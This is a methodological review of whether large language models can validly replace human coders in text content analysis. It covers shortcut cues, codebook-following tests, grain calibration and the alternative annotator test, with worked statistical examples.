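Both people and models score lower on long texts. In Bermejo and colleagues' study, students and models did worse on the longest tenth of the articles in every task except listing the municipalities, and the models often did better on these articles than the students did on the shorter ones. Scores also depend on the language of the text, but there is little evidence outside a few widely used languages. Of the 65 essay studies, 53 used English texts, and Haman's review reports poor results from 2023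 for languages with little text available for training.

Researchers can also make an abstract construct easier to code by dividing up the work. *A Practical Guide and Case Study on How to Instruct LLMs* (Farjam, Meyer and Lohkamp, 2025) replicates and extends an influential study of environmental communication. Haman describes its workflow as a sequence of separate steps for writing the prompt, classifying the text and judging the result, with a person overseeing the process. He reports that the workflow reproduced the experts' coding, ran on consumer hardware and extended the analysis to texts in several languages. Because a person supervised the model, this result doesn't show how well the model would code alone.

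## Does agreement show that a model is measuring the construct?

On some tasks, the best models agree with human coders about as closely as the coders agree with one another, but this doesn't show how the models arrive at their labels. When a model labels a comment correctly, the agreement score is the same whether the model applied the codebook's definition or relied on words that usually accompany the construct.

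### Right labels from surface cues

Pita (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, holding that agreement with human coders is evidence of a model's reliability but not of its validity, because the model may be taking a shortcut. A shortcut here means labeling a text from a surface cue, such as a word or a tone, that tends to occur with the construct but isn't part of its definition.

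Pita illustrates this with a robot and a boy who find an inscription in a cave about three people who died there. The robot notices the words about death and concludes that the inscription is a warning. The boy has learned that a warning tells readers to turn back. This inscription asks them to follow the names of the dead, so he concludes that it honours the dead. If most inscriptions about death were warnings, the robot would usually be right, and nobody could tell from its answers that it ignores how a text treats the dead.

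A script that only searches for keywords can agree closely with human coders. Suppose coders read 100 comments and find moral concern about suffering, the moral foundation called "care", in 20 of them. Words such as "hurt" and "suffer" occur in 18 of those 20 comments and in 4 of the other 80. A script that looks only for these words would agree with the coders on 94 comments and reach an alpha of 0.82, which passes the usual standard. On 100 hospital reports that all use these words to describe injuries and make no moral judgements, the same script would be wrong every time. Pita is therefore right that agreement on one set of texts can't show how a coder, whether a person or a model, reached the labels.

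The older evidence in Pita's paper that language models take such shortcuts is indirect. McCoy and colleagues (2019) trained models, including the early language model BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the models were tested on sentence pairs for which counting shared words gives the wrong answer, their accuracy fell below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels of the worked examples in prompts with random ones. Performance fell by at most 5%, which suggests that the examples mostly triggered associations the models already had.

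Pita acknowledges that both studies used simple language tasks. The result on worked examples also doesn't seem to carry over to coding with a codebook. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) relabelled the examples in prompts for coding political texts, and the models' labels shifted strongly towards the new ones.

### Does the model use the definition?

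A more direct test is to change the definition and see whether the labels change with it. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, use the word "protest" to show why this matters. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, but CAMEO, a codebook for political events, doesn't count gatherings in support of a person or policy as protests. A model that applied one general meaning of "protest" regardless of the codebook would produce the same data for both projects, and so would fail to measure what at least one of them meant by the word.

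Halterman and Keith devised seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook. Three check basic abilities: whether the model returns only labels in the codebook, whether it can name the category when given a definition copied from the codebook, and whether it correctly labels the codebook's own examples. Another test reverses or shuffles the order of the categories, which should not change the model's labels.

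The remaining tests are harder. In one, the researchers add a rule to the codebook that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and add a remark about elephants to the text. They try all four combinations of original and altered codebook and text, and the model passes only if it is right in every one. It should reject the label only when both the rule and the remark are present. In another test, placeholders such as LABEL_1 replace meaningful names such as "riot". In the last, the researchers swap the names among the definitions. If the definition of a riot now appears under "assassination", a model that follows the codebook should label riots "assassination".

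Halterman and Keith ran these tests on a codebook for political violence in Pakistan, using four open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three of the models did well on the basic checks, but all four changed some labels when the order of the categories changed. The two models given the harder tests did poorly on the elephant test, and their scores fell when the category names were swapped or replaced with placeholders.

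These two models had not agreed closely with the human labels to begin with (their F1 scores were 0.53 and 0.57), so the tests don't show that high agreement conceals shortcuts.

Mishra and colleagues repeated the swapping test in November 2026 on the same Pakistani codebook and on two others, one for American protests and one for party manifestos. The table shows the results for a small and a larger model on 200 texts per codebook.

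| Codebook | Model | Followed the swapped definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 56.0% | 27.5% |
| US protests | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan | Mistral 7B | 6.0% | 15.5% | 78.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| Party manifestos | Mistral 7B | 3.0% | 28.5% | 68.5% |
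| Party manifestos | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

On all three codebooks, both models kept the original label more often than they followed the new definition. The larger model followed the new definitions more often than the smaller one on two of the codebooks, but never on the manifestos.

Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models by training them further on human-labeled texts. Fine-tuning raised F1 under the original codebook in all six combinations of model and codebook. When the researchers swapped the definitions, the fine-tuned models kept the original labels 5 to 29 percentage points more often than the same models had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reliably increased the use of the new definitions in only one combination, by 2 points. This is good evidence for Pita's claim that a researcher can improve agreement without getting the model to apply the definition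 better.

Swapped names are a harsh test, however. A person who had to write "assassination" next to every riot would probably make mistakes too, and these experiments did not include people for comparison. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It warns that the swapped prompts still contained some of the original names, so the models may have been responding to contradictory instructions.

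Placeholder names are a fairer test because they don't attach a misleading name to any definition. In He and colleagues' study, models given a detailed codebook labelled 62% of news reports correctly with the real names and had an F1 of 0.52 with placeholders. When the models also reasoned step by step, accuracy with the real names was 64% and F1 with placeholders was 0.63. The small gap doesn't show that the models could perform as well without the real names, because accuracy and F1 are different measures, and the instructions and some of the definitions still mentioned those names. But a detailed codebook raised average F1 from 0.46 to 0.63 compared with a bare list of names, so the models were clearly using its contents.

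In the same study, reversing the order of the entries in the detailed codebook changed 21% of the labels, but accuracy stayed at about 62%. A researcher who checked only overall agreement with the reference labels would have missed this change.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, found mixed evidence in a study of toxic comments using nine models released between 2023 and early 2025. The models responded to definitions. With narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group, the share of comments they labelled toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points below the true share, and with broad definitions it was 9 to 13 points above. But definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvement together corrected only 35% of the errors that models had made when given just the name of the category, and only 21% of those made with more than 90% reported confidence.

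Some of those persistent errors may be errors in the reference labels. One definition borrowed from another data set gave slightly higher accuracy than the data sets' own definitions (82.6% against 82.0%), so the annotators may not have followed their definitions strictly either.

Casanova and colleagues also had each model generate its own explanation of the concept. Models whose explanations were closer to a data set's definition coded that data set more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between data sets. High agreement may therefore depend partly on whether the researcher's meaning of "toxic" matches the one the model already associates with the word. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models often default to the meaning they already associate with a label, especially in general tasks,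 and that explicit definitions help more in specialist tasks.

These experiments suggest that a written definition changes a model's labels, but that the model still partly relies on its existing concept of the category. This matters mainly when the two differ, as when a project uses a familiar word in an unusual sense. The swapping tests used open models of at most 70 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how far the best models of 2026 have overcome the problem.

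### Prompts that reverse the error

Pita's other main argument is that the prompt is part of the measuring instrument, so rewording it can change what is measured. The example is "authority", the moral foundation concerned with respect for hierarchy and tradition. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) the Reddit comments that Trager and colleagues' students had coded, and asked a separate yes/no question about each foundation. According to Pita, GPT-4 found about 15% of the comments that people had labelled "authority", and GPT-4 Turbo found about 5%.

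Bulla and colleagues (2025) instead listed all the foundations in one prompt and asked which applied. Pita reports that with this prompt, GPT-4 used "authority" far too often, and that only 13 to 19% of its "authority" labels were right. In a study by Abdurahman and colleagues (2024), the model assigned "authority" 96% more often than people did when the prompt had no worked examples, and 38% less often than people did when it had them. Labels for "care" stayed stable across all three studies.

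A prompt can change how much evidence a model needs before it answers "yes" without changing what the model treats as evidence. Pita therefore goes further than the evidence in concluding that a model whose error changes direction with the wording isn't measuring the construct. Suppose a model perfectly ranks 1,000 comments by how strongly they appeal to authority, and 100 of them really do. If one prompt leads it to label the top 15 and another the top 500, the first will miss 85 real cases and the second will produce 400 false alarms.

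A change of threshold probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Pita cites Bulla and colleagues' finding that the best model reached an F1 of 0.25 for authority, while the best human annotator reached 0.67 against the other coders. If the models had ranked the comments well, some prompt should have come closer to the human figure. The difference between the two foundations also fits the experiments on definitions. The theory's idea of care is close to the ordinary one of caring about suffering, whereas a comment can mention police, parents or presidents without appealing to authority as a moral value.

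Even a shift in the threshold alone rules out some uses of the labels. A researcher estimating the share of comments that appeal to authority would get an answer that depends on the prompt. Comparing two groups of comments under one prompt would be safer, but only if the threshold is the same for both groups.

### When people and models share a misleading cue

Agreement with people is also weak evidence if people rely on the wrong cue themselves. Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) could check for this in *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* because they knew which pairs had agreed to exchange contact details. They used transcripts of 964 four-minute speed dates between American students in 2007, and 23% of the pairs had agreed to the exchange. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) rated from 1 to 9 how likely each pair was to do so. Four people rated 500 of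 the same transcripts, and other raters watched the videos.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with the actual outcome at 0.12, compared with 0.13 for people who read transcripts and 0.31 for people who watched the videos. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, depending on the question and on whether the raters had read transcripts or watched videos. The model's ratings were thus closer to the human ratings than to the outcome that both were meant to predict.

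Matz and colleagues then looked for the cues behind the ratings, using a program that counts words in 117 categories. Positive tone had a correlation of 0.28 with GPT-4's ratings and 0.19 with human ratings, but only 0.05 with actual matches. Both sets of ratings seem to reflect an assumption that pleasant conversations lead to second dates. Neither set took account of references to money, which were among the better signs that a pair would not match.

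Pita also gives words of negation, such as "no" and "never", as an example of a shared cue, claiming that the model and the raters all mistook them for rejection. But negation correlated with GPT-4's ratings at −0.29 and with human ratings at only −0.06, so the mistake was mostly the model's. Positive tone is the better example.

Besides bad cues, missing information could explain the low accuracy. Transcripts leave out looks, voices and gestures, so even a perfect reader might not predict matches well. Two readers of the same transcript will also tend to agree more with each other than with an outcome that depends on things neither can see. If the construct were the warmth of the conversation, the readers could be measuring it well. Still, the study shows that agreement about warmth is not evidence that the readers detected attraction.

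GPT-4's ratings also reflected more than word counts, since a model based on all 117 word categories explained only about 12% of their variation. Adding the ratings to the daters' stated intentions slightly improved prediction, so the ratings contained some valid information that the daters themselves had not given.

### Grain calibration

Pita's remedy for shortcuts, called grain calibration, replaces a single question such as "Does this comment express care?" with several narrower ones that come from the theory. The "grain" is how finely the researcher divides the construct. Pita illustrates the procedure with the construct of care.

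The researcher begins with what the theory requires. A text expresses care if it presents a being that can feel as suffering, treats that suffering as morally relevant, and takes a stance towards it. Pita turns these requirements into three yes/no questions:

- Does the text refer to suffering or vulnerability?
- Is the welfare of a being that can feel at stake, as opposed to mere negative feeling?
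- Does the writer take an evaluative stance towards the suffering?

The model answers each question separately and must quote the words that justify its answer. If it can't answer a question reliably, the researcher divides that question further. An explicit rule then combines the answers into a label. For a construct that is either present or absent, Pita suggests logistic regression, which gives each answer a weight and turns the total into a probability:

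probability of care = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁ × suffering + b₂ × welfare + b₃ × stance.

Each answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the researcher estimates the weights from texts that people have labelled. Suppose the constant b₀ is −5 and each of the three weights is 2. Three invented comments would then score as follows:

| Comment | Suffering | Welfare | Stance | Probability of care |
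|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They left those dogs to starve, and it's unforgivable." | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.73 |
| "The clinic treated three children for burns on Tuesday." | Yes | Yes | No | 0.27 |
| "That season finale hurt. I'm still in pain." | Yes | No | No | 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, only the first comment counts as care. If the constant were −2, the weight for suffering 4 and the other two weights 0, all three comments would get a probability of 0.88. The researcher could see from the weights that the rule counted any mention of pain as care, even if it agreed with the human labels in a collection where most comments that mention pain are moral complaints.

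The researcher compares the weights with the theory, rewrites questions that don't work and estimates the weights again. The researcher also looks for two other signs when revising. If the answers to two supposedly separate questions are almost always the same, the construct may have been divided in the wrong place. If answers to the single question match human coding much better than the combined answers do, the model may be using a cue that the theory leaves out.

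This makes errors easier to trace, but it doesn't solve Pita's original problem. We still can't see how the model answers each small question, so it could judge "stance" from angry words alone. A quotation shows that the text contains relevant words, but not that they determined the answer, and Halterman and Keith caution that a model's explanations may not reflect how it reached its prediction. For example, Hou and colleagues (2024), whose work Pita discusses, divided the coding of students' comments into steps, but one of their prompts checked for words such as "think" and "believe" instead of testing whether the student had made an original argument.

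The weights are also hard to interpret. Because the researcher fits them to human labels, they show which answers predict the coders' labels, including any shortcuts the coders took. A weight near zero can mean that the rule ignores an essential component, or that nearly every comment about suffering in that collection condemns it, so the question about stance adds no information. Pita recommends judging the weights by the theory rather than by how much they raise agreement, but in the second case the low weight would not indicate a problem with either the theory or the data.

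There is little evidence so far that grain calibration works. Pita presents no data and leaves the demonstration on moral foundations to a later paper. The nearest evidence comes from the speed-dating study, in which Matz and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each transcript on 13 features, such as humour, flirtation and shared interests. Together, these ratings explained about twice as much of the variation in actual matches as GPT-4's direct prediction did.

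That is encouraging, but the direct prediction's correlation of 0.12 means it explained only about 1.4% of the variation, so twice as much is still very little. Matz and colleagues also fitted the weights to the actual matches, an advantage the direct prediction did not have. The 13 features came from GPT-4's explanations rather than from a theory of attraction, so the result supports asking several questions more than it supports Pita's way of choosing them.

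### Does the route matter?

One reply to Pita is that human coders' reasoning is hidden too. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a codebook for how politicians claim credit or shift blame after European Union summits. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who worked from the published codebook reached only about 0.43. Much of what the trained coders applied was apparently not in the written rules. If their labels are the standard, it seems odd to require a model to show its reasoning when the coders never had to show theirs.

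A model can even help uncover such unwritten rules. Fusaroli (2026) ran a workshop on coding how speakers repair misunderstandings in conversation. In *Qualitative coding schemes meet language models*, Fusaroli recommends that experts compare their codes with those of a model that applies the codebook literally. Where the codes differ, the experts may discover a rule that they follow but never wrote down.

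This reply shows that people deserve the same scrutiny, which Pita largely accepts, but a model's shortcuts can still do harm. A shortcut used by one of five coders who divide a collection equally affects a fifth of the labels, while a model's shortcut can affect all of them.

Nakamura and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that researchers establish validity by accumulating evidence and that agreement with careful human coders is one piece of it. Pita takes the demand for evidence about the coding process from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who in 1995 listed it as one of six aspects of validity. Nakamura and colleagues add that models and people have difficulty with the same texts, which they take as a sign that both respond to similar content.

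Agreement counts as evidence on this view, and a model that disagreed with every careful reader would be hard to defend. But if people and models find the same texts difficult, that is weaker evidence than it seems. If both relied on a positive tone to detect attraction, both would hesitate over the same lukewarm conversations.

A model can also measure a construct well without reasoning about it as a person would, just as a thermometer measures temperature by the expansion of a liquid. The model can use a surface cue as long as the cue and the construct occur together in the texts under study. But if the link is stronger in some texts than in others, for example because one group of authors uses "suffering" to condemn and another uses it to report, the model's errors will differ between the groups. Researchers can test for this without knowing how the model works internally.

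### Checks that go beyond agreement

Discriminant validity means that a measure of one construct doesn't merely track a neighbouring one. To test labels for care, a researcher could collect 100 comments in which people find anger or sadness but no moral concern. If the model labels 60 of them "care", it is largely detecting negative feeling. Pita cites Bestvater and Monroe (2023), who found that a more accurate classifier of sentiment was no better at identifying stance, meaning whether an author is for or against something. Because neighbouring constructs overlap, the researcher should compare how often the model and careful coders make this mistake.

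Predictive validity means that the labels predict something outside the text that the construct should affect. For example, if a model labels forum posts for loneliness, people whose posts it labels "lonely" should score higher on a loneliness questionnaire a month later. As the speed dates showed, labels may predict poorly because the text lacks the necessary information, so it helps to know how well human labels predict the same outcome.

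In a known-groups test, the researcher compares groups that, according to earlier evidence, should differ on the construct. People who have recently lost a partner should, on average, write lonelier posts than people who haven't. A model could pass by relying on words such as "funeral", which would show only that it can detect bereavement. Leaving out posts that mention the death makes this shortcut harder to use.

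Altered texts separate the cue from the construct more directly. In an example from He and colleagues, their codebook counts a report that an activist announced a hunger strike as a threat, a report that he staged one as a protest, and a report that he ended it after negotiations as yielding. The three sentences share most of their vocabulary, so a model that relies on "hunger strike" will get at least two of them wrong. The researcher can also replace typical words while keeping the meaning, in which case the label should stay the same. The test's weakness is that invented or edited texts may be clearer than real ones.

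A researcher can test whether a model applies the intended concept by changing the definition it is given. Suppose 10 of 100 news reports describe rallies in support of a politician, and the model codes all 100 twice, first with a definition of protest that includes such rallies and then with one that excludes them. Only those 10 labels should change. If none change, the model is using its own definition, and if 30 change, its labels are unstable.

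Tai and Li use the milder version with placeholder names. They compare each category's F1 with and without its real name, and treat a drop as a sign that the name is influencing the labels, but not as proof that the name is bad, since a well-chosen name should help.

A model can pass this last kind of test and still measure the wrong thing if the definition leaves out part of the concept. In *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), Halterman and Keith argue that a more accurate model can't fix this, because it will only apply the incomplete definition more consistently.

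## How does the alternative annotator test decide whether a model can replace a coder?

A researcher has to decide whether a model's labels are good enough to use instead of a person's. Most studies report how closely the model matches some reference labels and let readers judge whether the figure is high enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. At least three people and the model code the same sample of texts, usually 50 to 100, and the researcher checks whether the model's labels match the people's about as closely as the people's labels match one another.

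### What a score against majority labels leaves open

When several people have coded the same texts, researchers often treat the majority label as the reference and calculate the model's accuracy, F1 or kappa against it. Calderon and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for whether an F1 of, say, 0.6 is enough. A single standard couldn't suit every task. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual coders also disagree with the majority, so a person would not get a perfect score either, and a person's score would vary by task.

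A fixed cut-off can be misleading. A cut-off of 50% would have reversed the test's result on two of Calderon and colleagues' data sets. In one, crowd workers chose which of 16 relations held between two words, such as "shark" and "sharp", and two workers agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched their majority label on 38% of the items and passed the test. In the other, experts picked the better of two chatbot conversations and agreed 66% of the time. GPT-4o matched their majority label on 68% of the items but failed.

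Calculating the same score for each human coder and comparing it with the model's biases the comparison against the model, because each coder's own label helps form the majority. Suppose three coders and a model each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. A coder is in the minority only when the other two agree on the opposite answer, which happens on 16% of texts, so each coder matches the majority 84% of the time. The model, whose label doesn't count toward the majority, matches it only 74% of the time, although it is as accurate as the coders.

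### Leaving out one coder at a time

Calderon and colleagues avoid this bias by leaving out each coder in turn and scoring both that coder and the model against the coders who remain. For labels that are categories, the score on a text is

score = (remaining coders who gave the same label) / (all remaining coders).

For numerical ratings, the score is the typical distance from the remaining coders' ratings (the root mean squared error), with a minus sign so that a higher score is still better. The following table shows possible results for four texts when the researcher leaves out coder A.

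| Text | Coder A | Coder B | Coder C | Model | A's score | Model's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 | Model better |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0 | A better |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |

With three coders and a yes/no label, the model and coder A score differently on a text only if they disagree with each other while coders B and C agree. They tie on all other texts.

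The researcher then calculates two advantage probabilities:

ρ(model) = share of texts on which the model's score is at least as high as the coder's

ρ(coder) = share of texts on which the coder's score is at least as high as the model's

Ties count for both, so the two shares usually add up to more than 1. In the table, both are 0.75.

The next step is to test whether the model's share is too far below the coder's. How far is too far depends on the margin, which Calderon and colleagues write as ε (epsilon). The null hypothesis, which the researcher hopes to reject, is that the model falls short by the margin or more:

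ρ(model) ≤ ρ(coder) − ε.

To test it, the researcher gives each text a difference d, which is 1 if the coder did better, −1 if the model did better and 0 for a tie. The average of these differences, d̄, equals ρ(coder) − ρ(model). If s is their standard deviation and n the number of texts, the test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n).

A strongly negative t means that any lead the coder has over the model is reliably smaller than the margin, so the model "wins" against that coder. The procedure is therefore a non-inferiority test, as Omar and colleagues classify it. The t-test needs at least 30 texts. For smaller samples, Calderon and colleagues recommend a different test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

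With three coders there are three such comparisons, and each is another chance to win by luck. The comparisons also depend on one another, because each coder helps to form the standard for the others. Calderon and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins to at most 5%, even when the tests are dependent. The researcher sorts the p-values of the m comparisons from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with

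threshold(k) = (k / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

For three coders, the thresholds are about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The researcher finds the largest p-value that doesn't exceed its threshold, and counts that comparison and all those with smaller p-values as wins.

Finally, the winning rate, ω (omega), is the number of wins divided by the number of coders. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5, so with three coders it has to win against at least two. Calderon and colleagues chose 0.5 so that a passing model wins against at least half of the coders, and they suggest a stricter threshold where mistakes are more serious.

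### One comparison with 100 texts

Suppose the left-out coder does better than the model on 12 of 100 texts, the model does better on 8, and they tie on the other 80. The coder's advantage probability is 0.92 and the model's is 0.88. The mean difference is 0.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 and therefore a standard error of about 0.045.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 if the coders are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are skilled (trained students, for example) and 0.2 if they are trusted experts. The three margins give different results for the same labels:

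| Margin | Recommended for | t | p-value | Result before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Crowd workers | −1.3 | 0.09 | Model fails |
| 0.15 | Skilled coders | −2.5 | 0.008 | Model wins |
| 0.20 | Experts | −3.6 | 0.0003 | Model wins |

The coder did better than the model more often than the reverse, yet the model wins at two of the three margins. A win therefore means that the model is not much worse than this coder, and the margin determines how much worse is acceptable. At a margin of 0.2, the model would still win if the coder did better on 17 texts and the model on 8. The p-value would be about 0.014, and two such wins would be enough to pass a test with three coders.

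Calderon and colleagues set the largest margin for experts, even though researchers who pay for experts presumably care a lot about accuracy. They argue that replacing an expert saves more money and time than replacing a crowd worker, so a researcher can accept a larger loss of accuracy in return. They also want smaller margins when coders are unreliable, and crowd workers tend to be less reliable than experts.

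Both reasons are sensible, but they leave the researcher a lot of freedom in choosing the margin. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that the researcher can reasonably justify. In their data, the margin often determined whether a model passed, so a researcher who sets it after seeing the labels can often choose the result. At margins above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every data set, and at margins below 0.05 nearly every model failed. In their simulations, a model exactly as error-prone as the human coders passed with fewer than 50 texts at a margin of 0.2, but did not pass at margins below 0.1.

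The margin is also hard to relate to the purpose of a study. It limits how much more often the coder's label can fit the group better than the model's does, but it doesn't restrict the direction of the model's errors. A model that wrongly finds moral rhetoric in 10 texts and one that misses it in 10 texts could get the same result but would give different estimates of how common moral rhetoric is.

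A researcher who wants to claim that a model is better than people has to set the margin to zero. Calderon and colleagues describe this version of the test for cases where the right answers are known, such as exams. In their example, a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but outperforms only one of the three people, so its winning rate is 0.33.

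### Comparing models with each other

The winning rate is a poor way to rank models because it depends on the margin and ignores the size of each win. Calderon and colleagues instead rank models by the average advantage probability, the mean of ρ(model) over all left-out coders. They interpret it as the probability that the model's label is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen coder.

In the example with 100 texts, the model's value of 0.88 consists mostly of ties, and the coder's corresponding figure is higher. The value is easy to misread as 88% accuracy, and it means little without the coder's figure for comparison.

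Calderon and colleagues also prove that a model that always gives the majority label has an average advantage probability of exactly 1, which makes it the ideal model by this measure. If all three coders overlook an implicit demand in a passage and the model detects it, the model scores worse than each of them on that passage. The test is therefore open to the same objection as any agreement score, because a model that relies on the same misleading cues as the coders will do well on it.

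### Results from 2025

Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral v3) on ten data sets with between 3 and 50 coders each. With plain instructions and no examples, at least one model passed on eight of the ten. They then tried three other prompting techniques on five of the data sets: adding four worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and taking a majority vote over several models and prompts. This brought the number of data sets with at least one pass to nine, leaving only the comparison of chatbot conversations without one.

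The data set closest to ordinary content analysis consists of news articles about climate change. Four extensively trained coders with backgrounds in the social and political sciences answered 22 yes/no questions about how each article framed its subject, including whether it contained a moral message. They agreed 79% of the time. At a margin of 0.15, all the models except Mistral passed, and the two Gemini and two GPT models won against every coder.

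This is a good result against well-trained people, but it pools all 22 questions. A model could pass overall and still fail on the question about moral messages. Calderon and colleagues found such differences when they split up three other data sets. In one, experts had rated replies to posts by queer teenagers on ten qualities. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed on the data set as a whole. Five of the six models passed on whether a reply was sensitive, but none passed on whether it recognized the teenager's mental state. A researcher measuring several constructs therefore needs a separate test for each. Calderon and colleagues recommend applying the correction to all the p-values together, so five tests with three coders each would mean correcting 15 p-values.

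Worked examples helped nearly every model, but asking for step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases. The effect of examples was clearest for news summaries that three experts had rated from 1 to 5, where no model passed without them. With four examples, GPT-4o mini had an average winning rate of 0.77 over 100 random samples, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 0.59.

Part of this improvement probably came from the model learning how generously the experts scored. The experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. GPT-4o mini gave that score to 31% of summaries when it was shown no examples and to 84% when it was shown some. A model can improve its result this way without getting better at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones.

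### Later uses

The models in those experiments are now old, but researchers still use the test with newer ones. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues used it in *From Directions to Regions* (February 2026) to justify using GPT-5 mini to label patterns of activity inside language models. To interpret a pattern, a coder read the texts that produced it most strongly and decided whether they differed in meaning or in grammar. Three graduate and doctoral students and the model labelled 58 patterns. At a margin of 0.1, the model won against all three students, for a winning rate of 1.

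However, the students hardly agreed with one another. Their average kappa was 0.29, while the model's average kappa with them was 0.44. For coders who agree this little, Calderon and colleagues advise a margin below 0.1 and a larger sample. Shafran and colleagues write that the model "significantly outperformed" the students. The kappas suggest that it may have been the better coder, but a win at a margin of 0.1 establishes only that it was not much worse.

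On all 29 items in a second task, the three coders and the model agreed. Every difference is therefore zero, so calculating t would require dividing by zero. The winning rate of 1 adds no evidence beyond the perfect agreement.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (November 2026) applied the test on a larger scale, to the marking of students' answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of the 103 marking criteria (87%), but only 2,423 of the 5,787 combinations passed (42%). A researcher would therefore have to find the right configuration for each criterion to reach 87%, because a typical configuration passes much less often.

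Picking the best of many configurations also makes lucky passes more likely. There were about 56 configurations per criterion. If none should have passed, but each had an independent 2% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 68% of the time. Luck can't explain a pass rate of 42%, but it could account for a pass on a criterion where only one or two configurations succeeded. A researcher can guard against this by choosing the configuration on one set of texts and testing it on another.

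### Rare categories

Ties are a serious problem when a category is rare. Suppose three coders agree perfectly that 5 of 100 comments express a concern about purity, and a model answers "no" to all 100. The model ties with each coder on 95 comments and loses on 5. The mean difference is 0.05, and at a margin of 0.1, t is about −2.3 and the p-value about 0.012 in all three comparisons. All three results remain significant after the correction, so the model passes with a winning rate of 1 at the strictest of the recommended margins without finding a single case. Real categories can be even rarer, as in the Reddit corpus on moral language, where purity appeared in about 2% of comments.

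Something similar happened with the news summaries. Mistral gave 97% of them the top score for factual consistency. Its scores correlated at only 0.10 with the experts' scores, but it won against all three experts. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.62, but it won against none of them because it gave the top score to only about a third of the summaries.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and offer a variant that gives more weight to texts from rare categories. Each text gets the weight

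weight = (number of texts) / (number of texts with the same majority label),

where the majority label again comes from the remaining coders. In the purity example, each of the 5 positive comments has a weight of 20, and each of the 95 negative ones has a weight of about 1.05. The two categories now count equally. The model's advantage probability drops from 0.95 to 0.5, the coder's stays at 1, and the model clearly fails.

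Weighting makes the result less precise. Because 5 comments now carry half the weight, the 100 comments provide about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones would. A researcher studying a rare construct therefore needs many more texts, or a sample that deliberately includes more positive cases. The weighted version should still be the default for constructs such as moral rhetoric, because a model may pass the unweighted test just by rarely assigning a "yes".

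### Weak coders, experts and minorities

The test compares a model only with human coders, so the model looks better when those coders are bad. If three coders and the model all answered a yes/no question by tossing coins, the model and a left-out coder would disagree on about half of 100 texts, and the other two coders would agree with each other on about half of those. On these 25 or so texts, the model would match the other two coders about half the time, and the left-out coder would match them the rest of the time. The mean difference between the model and the left-out coder would be about 0 with a standard error of 0.05, so at a margin of 0.2, t would be about −4 and the model would win easily.

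Calderon and colleagues warn against using weak coders to help a model pass, and ask researchers to report how well the coders agreed. They also recommend smaller margins and more texts when agreement is low. In this example, a smaller margin makes the random model less likely to pass, but more texts alone would make it more likely to pass, because it really is no worse than the random coders. At a margin of 0.1, t would be about −2 with 100 texts, which is borderline, and about −4 with 400. This problem matters for constructs like emotive rhetoric, on which the three coders in Nakamura and colleagues' study agreed no better than chance.

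The best protection is to compare the model with experts, or at least with highly trained coders, as Calderon and colleagues recommend. Often only one expert is available, so they also propose a variant that recruits several less qualified coders and scores both them and the model against the expert. Each coder, like the model, gets 1 for a text if their label matches the expert's and 0 otherwise. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

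This version helps a researcher decide whether to give the remaining texts to the model or to a newly recruited assistant. The researcher must trust the expert, because nobody checks the expert's labels. Comparing the model with poor assistants still makes it look good, and Calderon and colleagues concede that their procedure can't fully prevent this misuse. If the coders differ in skill but none is a clear authority, the researcher can instead give each one a quality score. Labels from better coders then count for more in the standard, and so do the model's wins against those coders.

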